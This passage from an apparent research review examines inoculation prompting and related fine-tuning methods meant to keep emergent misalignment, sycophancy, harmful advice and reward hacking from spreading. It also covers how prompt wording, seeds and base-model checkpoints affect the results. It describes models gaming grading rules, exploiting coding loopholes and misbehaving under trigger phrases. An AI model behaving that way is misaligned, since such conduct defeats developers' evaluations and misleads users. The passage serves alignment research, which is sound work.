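| Dymkiewicz and colleagues | One fixed inoculation prompt in each of six setups | Three |
| Riché and Warncke | Several kinds of prompt, some with thousands of rewordings in one model | One |
| Shi and colleagues | 21 versions of each instruction | Two for the smaller models, one for the larger |

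Wichers and colleagues come closest to the crossed design, and their data would allow at least a rough estimate of the spread between wordings. Even in their paper, though, the error bars don't all measure the same thing. Most show the variation between training runs, but some charts in the appendix come from single runs, and their bars show only the variation between test questions. A reader comparing the two kinds of chart could easily conclude that the single runs are just as reliable.

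Dymkiewicz and colleagues calculate intervals that account for both training seeds and test answers, and they test their models under several families of evaluation prompts, which is more careful than most of this research. But each setup has only one inoculation prompt, so the intervals don't account for uncertainty about its wording. Riché and Warncke, by contrast, use many kinds of prompt but do only one run for each.

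The number of seeds needed depends on what the researcher measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs of the same recipe on a 35-billion-parameter model gave two accuracy scores near 76% and one of 68.7%. This range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe the researchers tried. Another behaviour varied from 3% to 41% across the same seeds, but all three models reasoned in Greek 100% of the time, as intended. A single run would have been enough to measure the reasoning language but badly misleading for accuracy and the other behaviour. The researchers recommend repeating the basic recipe before comparing variations of it, since this can take only one additional run.

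*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses a check that takes less compute. Its main results come from one fine-tuned model per setting, but the researchers repeated one setting five times, drawing a new sample of training documents each time, and got similar results. They deliberately chose a setting that had varied a lot in earlier work. They acknowledge that repeating one setting on one model, trained with an earlier version of the recipe, can't establish how much the other settings vary.

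Averages can also hide differences between individual runs. One bad run in three may be an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter, as the researchers suspect in the Greek experiment. The one complete failure in the Hitler experiment may be similar. A standard deviation describes such results poorly, so plotting every run is better.

### The base model is a source of variation too

Results from one starting model describe only that model, however many wordings and seeds are tested. Wen and colleagues took saved copies, or checkpoints, from different points in the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. They then measured how much probability each model gave to misaligned answers. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly during pretraining.

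The cause doesn't seem to be general instability, because the checkpoints' scores on common benchmarks were steady. Wen and colleagues suspect that the internal representations linking insecure code to broader bad behaviour can break down and recover during pretraining. Developers don't usually fine-tune intermediate checkpoints, so the variation between finished models could be smaller, although a finished model is also just one checkpoint from a pretraining run.

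Wen and colleagues didn't vary the training prompt, but if the effect of the data itself can change sign between checkpoints, the effect of a paraphrase might too. A ranking of wordings on one model is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on its next version, and averaging over more seeds wouldn't help. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* recommends reporting results separately for factors such as the choice of model, because averaging within one design doesn't reduce their influence.

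### Did the model learn differently, or just learn less?

Some variation follows a pattern that researchers can use. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one topic, then tested them on that topic and on others. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the length of training and several other settings. The trait rates on the two topics nearly always fell on a shared line:

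Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic).

Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the line accounted for 97% of the variation. Most changes to the training settings moved a model along the line, so a model that gave less bad advice on the new topic had usually also learned less on the trained topic.

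This gives researchers a baseline for comparing wordings. In an invented example, the line has α = −0.8 and β = 0.6. If a model trained under one wording shows the trait 90% of the time on the trained topic, the line predicts 49% on the new topic. If another wording lowers the first rate to 50%, the predicted second rate falls to 21%. That drop would mean the model had learned the trait less strongly, though it could be mistaken for containment of the trait to the trained topic. A wording that kept the first rate at 90% and cut the second to 5% would have reduced the trait's spread by more than weaker learning predicts. Both rates have to come from the same evaluation prompt, because a change of context could also move a model off the line.

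Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test different training prompts, so it is unknown whether paraphrases move models along this line or away from it. The line also varies between models. Predictions for a model left out of the fit explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. When models trained on extreme sports answered medical questions, the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

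The slope also depended on which layers were trained. With medical training and do-it-yourself questions, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Researchers who compare wordings should therefore keep the trained layers the same and fit a new line for each pair of topics.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a fine-tuning experiment should:

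- state whether its claim is about one exact prompt or about an instruction in general;
- print every training and evaluation prompt in full, including those that failed, and explain where the paraphrases came from;
- give the number of wordings and the number of training runs for each, and plot every run;
- explain whether each error bar covers test answers, seeds, wordings or some combination;
- include a model trained under an irrelevant prompt, and show results separately for each evaluation prompt;
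- retest a winning prompt with fresh seeds and new questions, show the average and worst prompts beside it, and give the baseline a similar search;
- show the original scores next to any relative changes, and how well the model learned the trained behaviour next to how far it spread;
- name the exact base model, the trained layers and the other training settings.

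## Can a good wording be picked before training?

A good wording can, to some extent, be picked before training. Researchers have tested two rules for choosing a training prompt without training on every candidate. For ordinary tasks, they pick the paraphrase under which the model already predicts the training answers best (the one with the lowest loss), which brings small but fairly consistent gains. For inoculation, they pick the prompt that most strongly elicits the unwanted trait. This helps weed out useless prompts, but nobody has shown that it can rank close paraphrases.

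### Lowest loss

Shi and colleagues call their method State-Adaptive Prompt Optimization, or SAPO. Before each new task, the developer does the following:

1. Ask a language model for about 20 rewordings of the original instruction, keeping any answer labels exactly as they are.
2. Draw a random sample of the training examples, such as 250 out of 1,000.
3. Put each rewording in front of the sampled questions and compute the current model's average loss on the correct answers. The model doesn't have to generate any text.
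4. Fine-tune on all the examples with the rewording that has the lowest loss.
5. Keep using that wording whenever the model performs the task.

They chose the loss after comparing ten signals on the 120 task sequences from their main experiment. Some signals depended only on the text, such as its word count, syllable count and reading grade. Others described how the model handled the task before training on it, including its loss and test scores. The rest measured how much these quantities varied between examples. Low loss had the highest average correlation with later scores on other tasks, and the correlation was not negative in any of the 15 training pairs. Because the loss was chosen as the best of ten signals on these data, its advantage there is probably a little exaggerated.

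### How much does it gain?

Shi and colleagues then tried SAPO on sequences of five or six tasks, with four models and up to four training methods. SAPO gave a higher final average score than the original instructions in 71 of 72 comparisons, by 1.1 points on average. The table shows some of the larger and smaller changes, in points. A positive number is an improvement in every column.

| Model and training method | Tasks | Final average | Retention of earlier tasks | Effect on tasks still to come |
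|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, new adapter for each task | Generation | +2.36 | +0.56 | −0.13 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, penalty for changing important weights | Generation | +4.93 | +1.40 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3-8b, new adapter for each task | Generation | +0.58 | +0.44 | −0.23 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, adapters kept at right angles to each other | Classification | −0.35 | +0.43 | +0.01 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, penalty for changing important weights | Classification | +1.17 | +1.90 | −1.79 |

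Retention got worse in four of the 72 comparisons, and the effect on later tasks got worse in seven. Most of these losses were well under a point. The comparisons share many tasks, so they are much weaker evidence than 72 independent tests would be.

The most convincing results come from TRACE, a benchmark whose tasks include Chinese text, mathematics and code. Unlike the other sequences, TRACE doesn't reuse datasets from the experiment that led to the choice of loss. SAPO raised the final average in all 12 TRACE comparisons, by a mean of 1.6 points.

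A better training method can still help more than a better wording. On the tasks in the top row, SAPO raised the average from 35.9 to 38.2, while keeping the original instructions and mixing in examples from earlier tasks raised it to 45.5.

In the reverse test, choosing the paraphrase with the highest loss lowered the final average by 1.1 points, about as much as choosing the one with the lowest loss raised it. The human-written instructions were therefore about average, and SAPO's gains don't come only from replacing bad ones.

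Step 5 makes the gains harder to interpret, though, because SAPO changes the evaluation prompt as well as the training prompt. A low-loss wording might score better partly because it is a clearer request at test time. Wording made little difference to performance on a task the model had just learned, but it could matter more once later tasks have disturbed the skill. Testing every model under the original instructions would show how much of the gain comes from training. The correlations that led to the rule don't have this problem because they came from tests with fixed instructions.

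It is also unclear whether the choice of wording has to adapt to the model's state, as SAPO's name suggests. Shi and colleagues don't compare SAPO with choosing all the wordings once, before the first task.

### Candidates and cost

The rule doesn't seem to need an especially good paraphraser. On one mixed sequence with Qwen3-8b, Shi and colleagues generated the candidates with three different models:

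| Paraphraser | Gain with a new adapter for each task | Gain with adapters at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.89 | +1.07 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +1.47 | +1.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.66 | +0.55 |

The number of candidate paraphrases may matter more. With 10, the results were erratic and sometimes worse than with the original instruction. With 20, they were consistently better, and using 50 added little.

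The difference between 10 and 20 candidates is larger than we would expect. If the losses follow a normal curve, the lowest of 10 averages about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 20 about 1.9, and the lowest of 50 about 2.2. Using 10 candidates should therefore give roughly four fifths of the benefit of using 20. These results average only two seeds, so some of the erratic behaviour may be chance.

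Checking 20 wordings on 250 examples takes 5,000 forward passes, in which the model only computes predictions. Training on 1,000 examples for ten epochs takes 10,000 passes that also compute gradients, each using about three times as much compute as a forward pass. The search therefore adds about 17% to the compute. In practice, it added 15 minutes to runs of two to three hours. With only one epoch of training, the search would take about 1.7 times as much compute as the training.

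### Strongest elicitation

Wichers and colleagues propose a different rule for inoculation prompts:

1. Write several prompts that ask for the unwanted trait.
2. Before fine-tuning, let the model answer a set of questions under each prompt.
3. Measure how strongly the answers show the trait.
4. Fine-tune with the prompt that elicits it most, and remove that prompt at test time.

The rule follows from the surprise explanation of inoculation, and Anthropic presents it as a way to choose a prompt without paying for fine-tuning.

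To test this, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction elicited the trait and compared that with how well the model behaved after training under the instruction. The coding experiment used Mistral's chat model, Mixtral Instruct. The intervals below are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the number of instructions.

| Experiment | Instructions | Correlation | Interval |
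|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating code, Mixtral | 10 | 0.57 | −0.09 to 0.88 |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 21 | 0.57 | 0.18 to 0.80 |
| Biased reviews | 9 | 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Insulting replies | 9 | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.93 |

All four correlations are positive, but they include neutral and irrelevant instructions as well as inoculation prompts. The nine review instructions, for example, include one about shoe sizes. The correlations may therefore overstate how well the rule ranks serious candidates. Suppose three useless instructions and six useful ones form two clusters, separated by five times the standard deviation within each. The correlation would be about 0.85 even if elicitation predicted nothing within either cluster.

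The equation that Wichers and colleagues use to explain inoculation also implies that the training prompt should elicit little of the *wanted* trait. Suppose the model starts at 20 on a 100-point scale for that trait, and the training answers show it at 80. If everything the model learns carries over to the neutral prompt, training with a prompt that leaves the trait at 20 raises the model's score under the neutral prompt to 80. Training with a prompt that raises the trait to 60 brings that score only to 40. Developers should therefore measure both the wanted and unwanted traits under each candidate prompt.

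### Where elicitation misleads

In the sycophancy experiment, three instructions often got the model to agree with wrong answers but worked badly as inoculation prompts. With Mixtral, a prompt that showed an example of a cheating solution, rather than describing the cheating, elicited no cheating before training but worked well as an inoculation prompt.

The rule couldn't rank prompts for the base version of Qwen2-7B because every prompt scored zero for elicitation. The model never cheated when asked, which Wichers and colleagues attribute to its lack of instruction tuning.

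The rule was more reliable for rejecting candidates in the sycophancy experiment, where every instruction that elicited no extra sycophancy also failed as an inoculation prompt. But the Mixtral and Qwen results show that the rule can still reject a good prompt.

Riché and Warncke tested the rule again and found it a good heuristic, but it did not explain all their results. For example, their irrelevant prompts elicited none of the traits but still suppressed some of them. Strong elicitation can also be a warning sign that a prompt leaves the model almost nothing to learn.

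*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a larger test on a rebuilt version of the greatest common divisor task, with 16 prompts in each of two positions and four seeds. How strongly a prompt elicited sycophancy before training only weakly predicted how well that prompt would work, and only roughly indicated which position was better. Putting the prompt after the user's message reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by up to 55.3 points for individual prompts.

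However, the models genuinely corrected the user less than 0.6% of the time in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, avoided committing to an answer, or kept the user's mistake while appearing to disagree. Choosing the prompt that best reduces agreement therefore wouldn't have produced a model that corrects its users, so the developer also has to measure what the model does when it doesn't agree.

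### The best of ten rephrasings

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) used elicitation to choose among rewordings of a single prompt. They wanted a strong prompt to compare with their main proposal, which replaces the inoculation prompt with a temporary adapter that produces the unwanted trait during training.

Four of the nine experiments by Riché and colleagues concerned emergent misalignment. In these, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." often failed to make the model misbehave before training, as did prompts for specific faults, such as "You give dangerous medical advice." The researchers suspect the models were refusing harmful requests. They generated ten rephrasings of the "malicious, evil" prompt and kept the one that elicited the most misalignment: "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

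This is a loose paraphrase. It presents the task as a performance, which may make a model more likely to comply, and it changes the assistant into an advisor, which fits training data full of bad advice. Riché and colleagues trained models with this prompt and the original but not with the other nine rephrasings, so their experiment can't show whether elicitation ranked the ten rephrasings correctly. For their main comparison, they also chose among the villain prompt, the original and the specific prompt separately in each experiment, based on results after training.

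Searching for a better wording may not help if the model can't or won't show the trait at all. In three other experiments, the unwanted traits were writing in a new cipher, producing hate speech, and, in a base model, flattering users. The prompts elicited little of these traits, and inoculation prompting was among the least effective methods. The cipher prompt explained the letter shifts in detail, but the model still couldn't carry them out, so a clearer paraphrase probably wouldn't have helped.

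### Which rule for which job?

The two rules have different aims, so they can favour different prompts:

| | Lowest loss | Strongest elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | The training answers | A way to score the unwanted trait |
| What the model does | Predicts the given answers | Writes its own answers |
| What the rule optimises | How predictable the whole answer is | How strongly one trait appears |
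| Intended benefit | Better scores on other tasks | Less of the trait under ordinary prompts |
| Main evidence | 20 paraphrases of each instruction | 9 to 21 instructions with different meanings |

Suppose the training answers are playful and in French, and the developer wants to teach only the French. The prompt "Answer in playful French" would probably have the lowest loss, but it would make the model learn less of both traits. A better inoculation prompt is "Give a playful answer", which names only the unwanted trait. Lowest loss is therefore a poor rule for choosing an inoculation prompt unless the developer can separate the loss due to the unwanted trait from the rest.

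Close paraphrases may also be hard to compare by elicitation because they can elicit a trait at nearly the same rate. A developer would need about 430 answers per wording to have an 80% chance of telling a 90% rate from a 95% rate. Collecting them usually still takes less compute than training a model for each wording, but scoring subtle traits reliably may be harder than collecting the answers.

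Only the lowest-loss rule has evidence from paraphrases of the same instruction, and some of those paraphrases change the request slightly. The evidence for elicitation comes mostly from prompts with different meanings. Wichers and colleagues include both "behave" and "respond" wordings in their sycophancy comparison, but they don't discuss whether elicitation would have predicted which one worked better.

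For inoculation, it would therefore be safer to use elicitation to shortlist prompts than to pick a single one. A developer could drop most prompts that elicit nothing, keep one or two example-based prompts in case the rule is wrong about them, and train small trial models with the shortlisted prompts. The trials should measure both the wanted and unwanted traits under ordinary prompts.

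## Can training be made less dependent on one wording?

Training can be made less dependent on one wording, but only partly. Choosing a good wording in advance, as SAPO does, still leaves the model training on a single sentence. Other methods change the training itself by using many wordings, showing the model when not to misbehave, penalizing changes to its default behaviour, or replacing the sentence with something else. These methods all weaken some unwanted links between a behaviour and its training prompt but leave others in place.

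### Many wordings in one training run

The simplest method is to give the training examples different versions of the same instruction. A developer can build the pool like this:

1. Write one reference prompt and ask a language model for many rewordings, varying the sentence structure as well as the vocabulary.
2. Remove duplicates and any version that changes the request.
3. Keep some wordings back for testing.
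4. Assign the others in rotation or at random, so that no wording goes mainly with one topic or kind of answer.

A small extension of the toy model of log-odds shows what a pool can and can't do. Suppose that the log-odds of a trait under a wording *t* are

z_t = a + c + b_t,

where a is shared by all prompts, c only by the prompts in the pool, and b_t belongs to one wording. The part c could stand for the request itself, or just for the presence of an unusual system prompt. With *m* wordings, every training example pushes on a and c, but only one in *m* pushes on a given b_t. The default prompt therefore gets a share of 1/(2 + 1/m) of the total rise. If the trait starts at 10% under every prompt and training stops at 99%, the rates afterwards are:

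| Wordings in the pool | Default prompt | A new wording of the same request | A wording from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 91% | 99% |
| 64 | 76% | 99% | 99% |

After training on 64 wordings, a new wording works as well as those used in training. But a 23-point gap remains between the pool and the default prompt, and adding more rewordings won't close it because they all share c. The trait also becomes more common under the default prompt, which helps if the developer wants the trait and hurts otherwise. That fits the mixed results Riché and Warncke got from mass rephrasing.

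### A new word in 64 sentences

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined a prompt pool with a more ambitious idea. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary, a "quarantine token" with no earlier meaning, and tried to teach the model that bad behaviour belongs with it. They did this in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning:

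1. Train a base model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of old pretraining data. The documents show AI systems misbehaving in a mode marked by the token and explain that they behave normally elsewhere.
2. Teach the model to chat with 200,000 ordinary conversations.
3. Fine-tune it on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. The system prompt always places the assistant in the special mode, but in 64 versions that vary the phrasing and the position of the token.
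4. Test the model without the token.

The main experiments used Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. On new questions about the same three topics, the midtrained model's misalignment rate was 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model trained with the same 64 sentences without midtraining. On six broader tests, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. The documents had therefore given the token a useful meaning.

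The boundary was leaky, though. O'Brien and colleagues added three ordinary words to the test prompt:

| System prompt at test time | Same topics | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the rates were 0.00 and 0.02 under all four prompts, so the cues themselves don't cause the misbehaviour. With the word "quarantine", the model gave risky advice about as often as the model without midtraining. Yet the instructions for generating the documents banned the ordinary word "quarantine", so the model probably didn't learn to link the word and the token by seeing them used interchangeably.

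All 64 sentences said that the assistant was in some special mode, so in the toy model's terms they varied b_t but shared a large c. The cues may have worked because of their meaning or because they repeated the "in … mode" pattern. Testing a harmless cue such as "in standard mode" would help separate these explanations.

The reinforcement learning experiments had similar problems. O'Brien and colleagues drew each training prompt from a pool of eight, then tested the models with a prompt saying that the assistant was *not* in the special mode. One of the three runs was misaligned on both tests, and another still gave risky advice but did better on general questions. The third improved on both tests but still showed some misaligned behaviour.

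In another version, every question ended with formatting rules, and training rewarded the model for following them as well as for giving dangerous advice. Adding such rules to the test questions brought back some of the misalignment. Training with a pool of system prompts can't remove the effect of this cue, because the cue is in the user's message.

Ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 paraphrases of a request for harmful advice, did better than the new method on the training topics and about equally well on the broader tests, and it needed no midtraining. The new method gave inconsistent results in a 30-billion-parameter model and mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one. More documents didn't reliably help. In a separate series of runs, the rate on the training topics was 0.26 with 300 million tokens and 0.38 with 1.8 billion.

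### Examples of when not to misbehave

If every training prompt asks for the unwanted trait, the model never sees how to behave when nobody asks for it. *Stratified inoculation prompting*, which Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose, supplies those examples:

1. Find a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one.
2. Repeat them until they fill a larger share of the training run.
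3. Give them varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait.
4. Give all the other examples one fixed inoculation prompt.
5. Remove the added prompts at test time.

In the main experiments, 250 clean examples made up 5% of a dataset of about 5,000. Repeating each about five times raised their share to 25%, while the total amount of training stayed the same. The researchers drew prompts for these examples equally from four groups: neutral prompts, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite behaviour, and explicit orders to reject the inoculation prompt. A language model wrote 1,000 prompts for the facts group and 1,000 for the opposite requests. The researchers assigned prompts after repeating the examples, so copies of the same example could have different prompts.

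They tested six combinations of traits, with three seeds each. The table shows *leakage*, the average score (from 0 to 100) for the unwanted trait across six kinds of test prompt that don't request it.

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Model | Standard inoculation | Stratified inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / sycophancy | Mistral Small 3.2, 24B | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| French / capital letters | Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.1 | 5.2 |
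| Stating its confidence / poetic style | Llama 3.1, 8B | 21.0 | 14.1 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | Qwen2.5, 7B | 62.5 | 31.6 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | OLMo 2, 32B | 79.1 | 28.6 |
| Advice for different conditions / dangerous medical advice | Llama 3.1, 70B | 72.9 | 29.7 |

Leakage fell in all six cases, and the models usually kept more of the wanted trait. The score for French, for example, rose from 52.9 to 71.2. The score for technical terms was an exception, falling from 87.9 to 80.1. Emergent misalignment also fell in all three experiments with harmful advice, including a drop from 29.3% to 10.6% with the medical data.

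Some of the benefit might come from training on the clean examples more often. To check this, Dymkiewicz and colleagues ran standard inoculation with the same repeated examples, keeping the inoculation prompt on all of them. The repetition reduced leakage and preserved more of the wanted trait, but the stratified method still did better on both measures on average, so the choice of prompts also matters.

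Another comparison used each clean example only once. Averaged over the six cases, leakage was 53 when every example had the inoculation prompt, 43 when the clean examples had "You are a helpful assistant." and 35 when they had varied prompts. The order was different for poetic style, where the three scores were 20, 30 and 24.

The kind of variety also mattered. Leaving out the explicit rejections raised leakage by 2.0 points, and leaving out the requests for opposite behaviour raised it by 1.5. The effects of leaving out neutral prompts or unrelated facts were too small to distinguish from chance. A developer with a limited pool of prompts should probably include some that contradict the inoculation prompt, not just many ways of saying "be helpful".

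The method depends heavily on the clean examples being free of the unwanted trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced 5% of them with answers that showed the trait, average leakage rose from 22.4 to 29.7. The replacements were only about 12 distinct examples, filling 60 of the roughly 5,000 places in the training run. With half of the clean set contaminated, leakage reached 58.9, worse than standard inoculation. The opposite mistake, putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt, did little harm. Leakage was 20.1 even when half of the inoculated examples had clean answers. When a developer is unsure about an example, inoculating it is therefore safer than treating it as clean.

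A developer could also discard the mixed data and train only on the 250 clean examples. Repeating them 20 times led to less leakage than the stratified method, but the models learned less of the wanted trait. In the financial case, nearly half of the answers were also too garbled to score.

After stratified inoculation, the model's behavior still depends strongly on one sentence. After training on French and capitals, the capitals score was 90.6 under the exact inoculation prompt, "You write every response in ALL CAPS.", but only 14.0 under other requests for capitals. In all three cases with harmful advice, harmless prompts with a structure similar to the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice.", also caused more leakage than other kinds of harmless prompt.

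Replacing some of the answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakens this trigger. The trait's score under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share of answers replaced, up to 50%, the largest share tested, but a substantial part of the trait remained.

### Penalizing changes to the default persona

Zhao and colleagues take a different approach with *persona-preserving regularization*. They let the model learn under its training prompt, but add a penalty if its answers change under the default prompt. For supervised fine-tuning, with training prompt *t*, default prompt *d*, original model p₀ and current model p_θ, the loss is

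−E log p_θ(y | t, x) + E KL(p₀(· | d, x) ‖ p_θ(· | d, x)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A simpler version of the method samples answers from the original model under the default prompt and mixes them into the training data.

In one test, Qwen3-4B was trained to reward hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The penalty cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 69.0% to 74.2%. With Llama-3.1-8B, hacking under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%. The penalty therefore made hacking depend more on the training prompt, which helps contain an unwanted trait but would be a drawback for a skill that the developer wants the model to use everywhere.

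For reinforcement learning, the loss becomes

L_RL(θ; t) + w E KL(p_θ(· | d, x, y) ‖ p₀(· | d, x, y)),

where the average runs over answers y that the current model writes under the default prompt. Reversing the two models inside the KL makes the penalty large when the current model writes something the original would rarely have written, such as a newly discovered exploit. The weight w was 0.05.

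Zhao and colleagues tested this on the same programming problems they used with their loophole prompt. They trained under the plain programmer prompt with three seeds. The accuracy figures below are averages over the four test prompts.

| Training method | Reward hacking, lowest to highest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 44.0% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 23.3–45.1% | 39.1% |
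| With an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

The ordinary penalty, which keeps the model close to the original under the training prompt, also stopped the hacking but prevented most of the improvement. The fall in hacking is far too large to be chance. The accuracy figures are less certain, because they come from 150 problems and varied by up to six points between seeds.

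Hacking almost disappeared under the training prompt as well, unlike in supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the model less likely to find the exploit, so training reinforces it less often. If they are right, the method may help less with a model that hacks often when training begins.

With the weight reduced to 0.01, the model still hacked 7.6% of the time when the prompt described the loophole and encouraged its use. Larger weights lowered this rate but eventually reduced accuracy.

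A penalty of this kind can also hold back wanted traits. When Riché and colleagues penalized changes in a model's answers to neutral questions, the method did worse overall than inoculation prompting at teaching the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They point out that such a penalty looks strong in tests where the developer wants no generalization, but their experiments needed the wanted trait to spread.

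### Replacing the sentence with an adapter or a vector

Inoculation adapters remove the inoculation prompt altogether. Riché and colleagues train them in three steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the data that show both traits.
3. Remove the first adapter and deploy the second.

During the second step, a layer uses W + A_unwanted + A_task, and training changes only A_task. Because A_unwanted already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on A_task to learn it. In deployment, A_unwanted is removed and the layer uses W + A_task.

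In one experiment, the researchers wanted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to learn French from dangerous sports advice without becoming broadly misaligned. To create the first adapter's training data, they had another model rewrite 5,000 ordinary answers to make them extremely misaligned. Their method reduced emergent misalignment more than inoculation prompting did and kept a similar amount of French.

Using an adapter has the clearest advantage over inoculation prompting when no prompt can elicit the trait, as with the new cipher, where inoculation prompting failed. The training answers in that experiment were in French, with every word encrypted. When one adapter already produced the cipher, the task adapter learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

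In *preventative steering*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the developer derives a vector that points towards the unwanted trait, adds it to the model's internal activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Riché and colleagues tested a version in which the layer passes on h + 5v, where h is the activation and v is the vector. Steering worked well in two of their three experiments with hard-to-elicit traits, while the adapters worked in all three.

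Across nine experiments, the adapters had the best average trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the confidence intervals were wide. The basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or steering. Two variants with trainable gates, which adjust the adapter's strength for each input, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less.

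The basic adapter also created fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. The variant that gates both adapters kept the most of the wanted trait but still had several unexpected triggers.

Both methods still depend on how prompts are worded. The adapter's training data comes from a rewriting model that follows a prompt, and Riché and colleagues derived their steering vectors from inoculation prompts. A different prompt could produce different examples or a different vector.

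### What each method leaves behind

| Method | What it needs | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pool | Many checked rewordings | Dependence on one exact phrasing | Cues shared by the whole pool |
| Midtraining with a new token | A base model and a large set of synthetic documents | Some spread of misalignment | Sensitivity to related words, model size and amount of data |
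| Stratified inoculation | A small, reliably clean set of examples | Much of the leakage under ordinary prompts | The trait under the inoculation prompt, and some leakage under similar ones |
| Persona-preserving regularization | The original model's predictions during training | Spread beyond the training prompt; reward hacking in one coding task | In supervised training, the trait under its own prompt |
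| Inoculation adapter | Examples of the unwanted trait and an extra training run | Traits that no prompt elicits | A trade-off between suppressing one trait and keeping the other |
| Preventative steering | A vector for the trait and a suitable strength | Some traits that prompts can't elicit | Dependence on how the developer derives the vector |

None of these groups reports training separate models on several paraphrases of its own prompts and comparing the results. O'Brien and colleagues mixed all 64 wordings into each model's training data, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues used one inoculation prompt per experiment. Zhao and colleagues tried their supervised penalty with four unusual system prompts, including a random code and a date, and the penalty confined misalignment with all four. But those prompts differ in meaning, and the reinforcement learning result comes from a single training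 prompt.

Riché and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of wording. In their four experiments on emergent misalignment, they derived steering vectors from three prompts, including the "malicious, evil" prompt and its looser "villainous and wicked" paraphrase. However, their main comparison shows only the vector that worked best in each experiment, so it doesn't show how much the choice of wording mattered.

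## What does this mean for repeating alignment results?

Other groups have repeated the main result on inoculation prompting several times, but mostly with the original sentence or one much like it. These repeats are good evidence that particular prompts work in particular models, but much weaker evidence that inoculation works with whatever wording a developer chooses. Some attempts to repeat the result have also failed.

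### Rerunning, rebuilding and rewording

Repeating an experiment can mean three different things:

- *Rerunning* it means using the same code, data and prompts, perhaps with new seeds.
- *Rebuilding* it means following the published description with new code, and often with a different model, grader or test prompt.
- *Rewording* it means changing only the phrasing of the training prompt and training again.

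We should expect results to differ more between two runs when the wording changes than when it stays the same. In the invented example from the discussion of chance, the standard deviation was 12 points between wordings and 4 points between seeds. The difference between two runs with the same wording would then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 4²) = 5.7 points. If two groups each wrote their own prompt, the standard deviation of the difference would be √(2 × (12² + 4²)) = 17.9 points. The two groups could easily get results 18 points apart without either making a mistake.

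How much repetition a claim needs depends on how general it is:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "This prompt reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1" | A rerun with new seeds |
| "Inoculation can reduce misalignment" | A successful rebuild by another group |
| "Inoculation reduces misalignment" | Rewordings, in several models and datasets |

A developer who reads the last claim will probably write a new prompt for a new trait, so evidence about one sentence isn't enough to support it. If a rebuild with a different prompt fails, that counts against the last claim but not the other two.

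Even rerunning an experiment can be difficult for outsiders. Tan and colleagues released their code, but they trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with its recommended settings, so others can rerun those experiments only while OpenAI keeps offering that model. Wichers and colleagues also released their code, and they used models that anyone can download.

Rebuilding an experiment from the paper alone also risks copying the paper's mistakes. One of Tan and colleagues' datasets contains answers that game a stated grading rule, such as a glossary padded with repeated terms because the user promised to count them. Their appendix should give the grading prompt for this behaviour, but it apparently repeats the one for insecure code. A researcher who copied it would have the grader check these answers for security flaws instead of for gaming the rule.

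### Other models, other datasets

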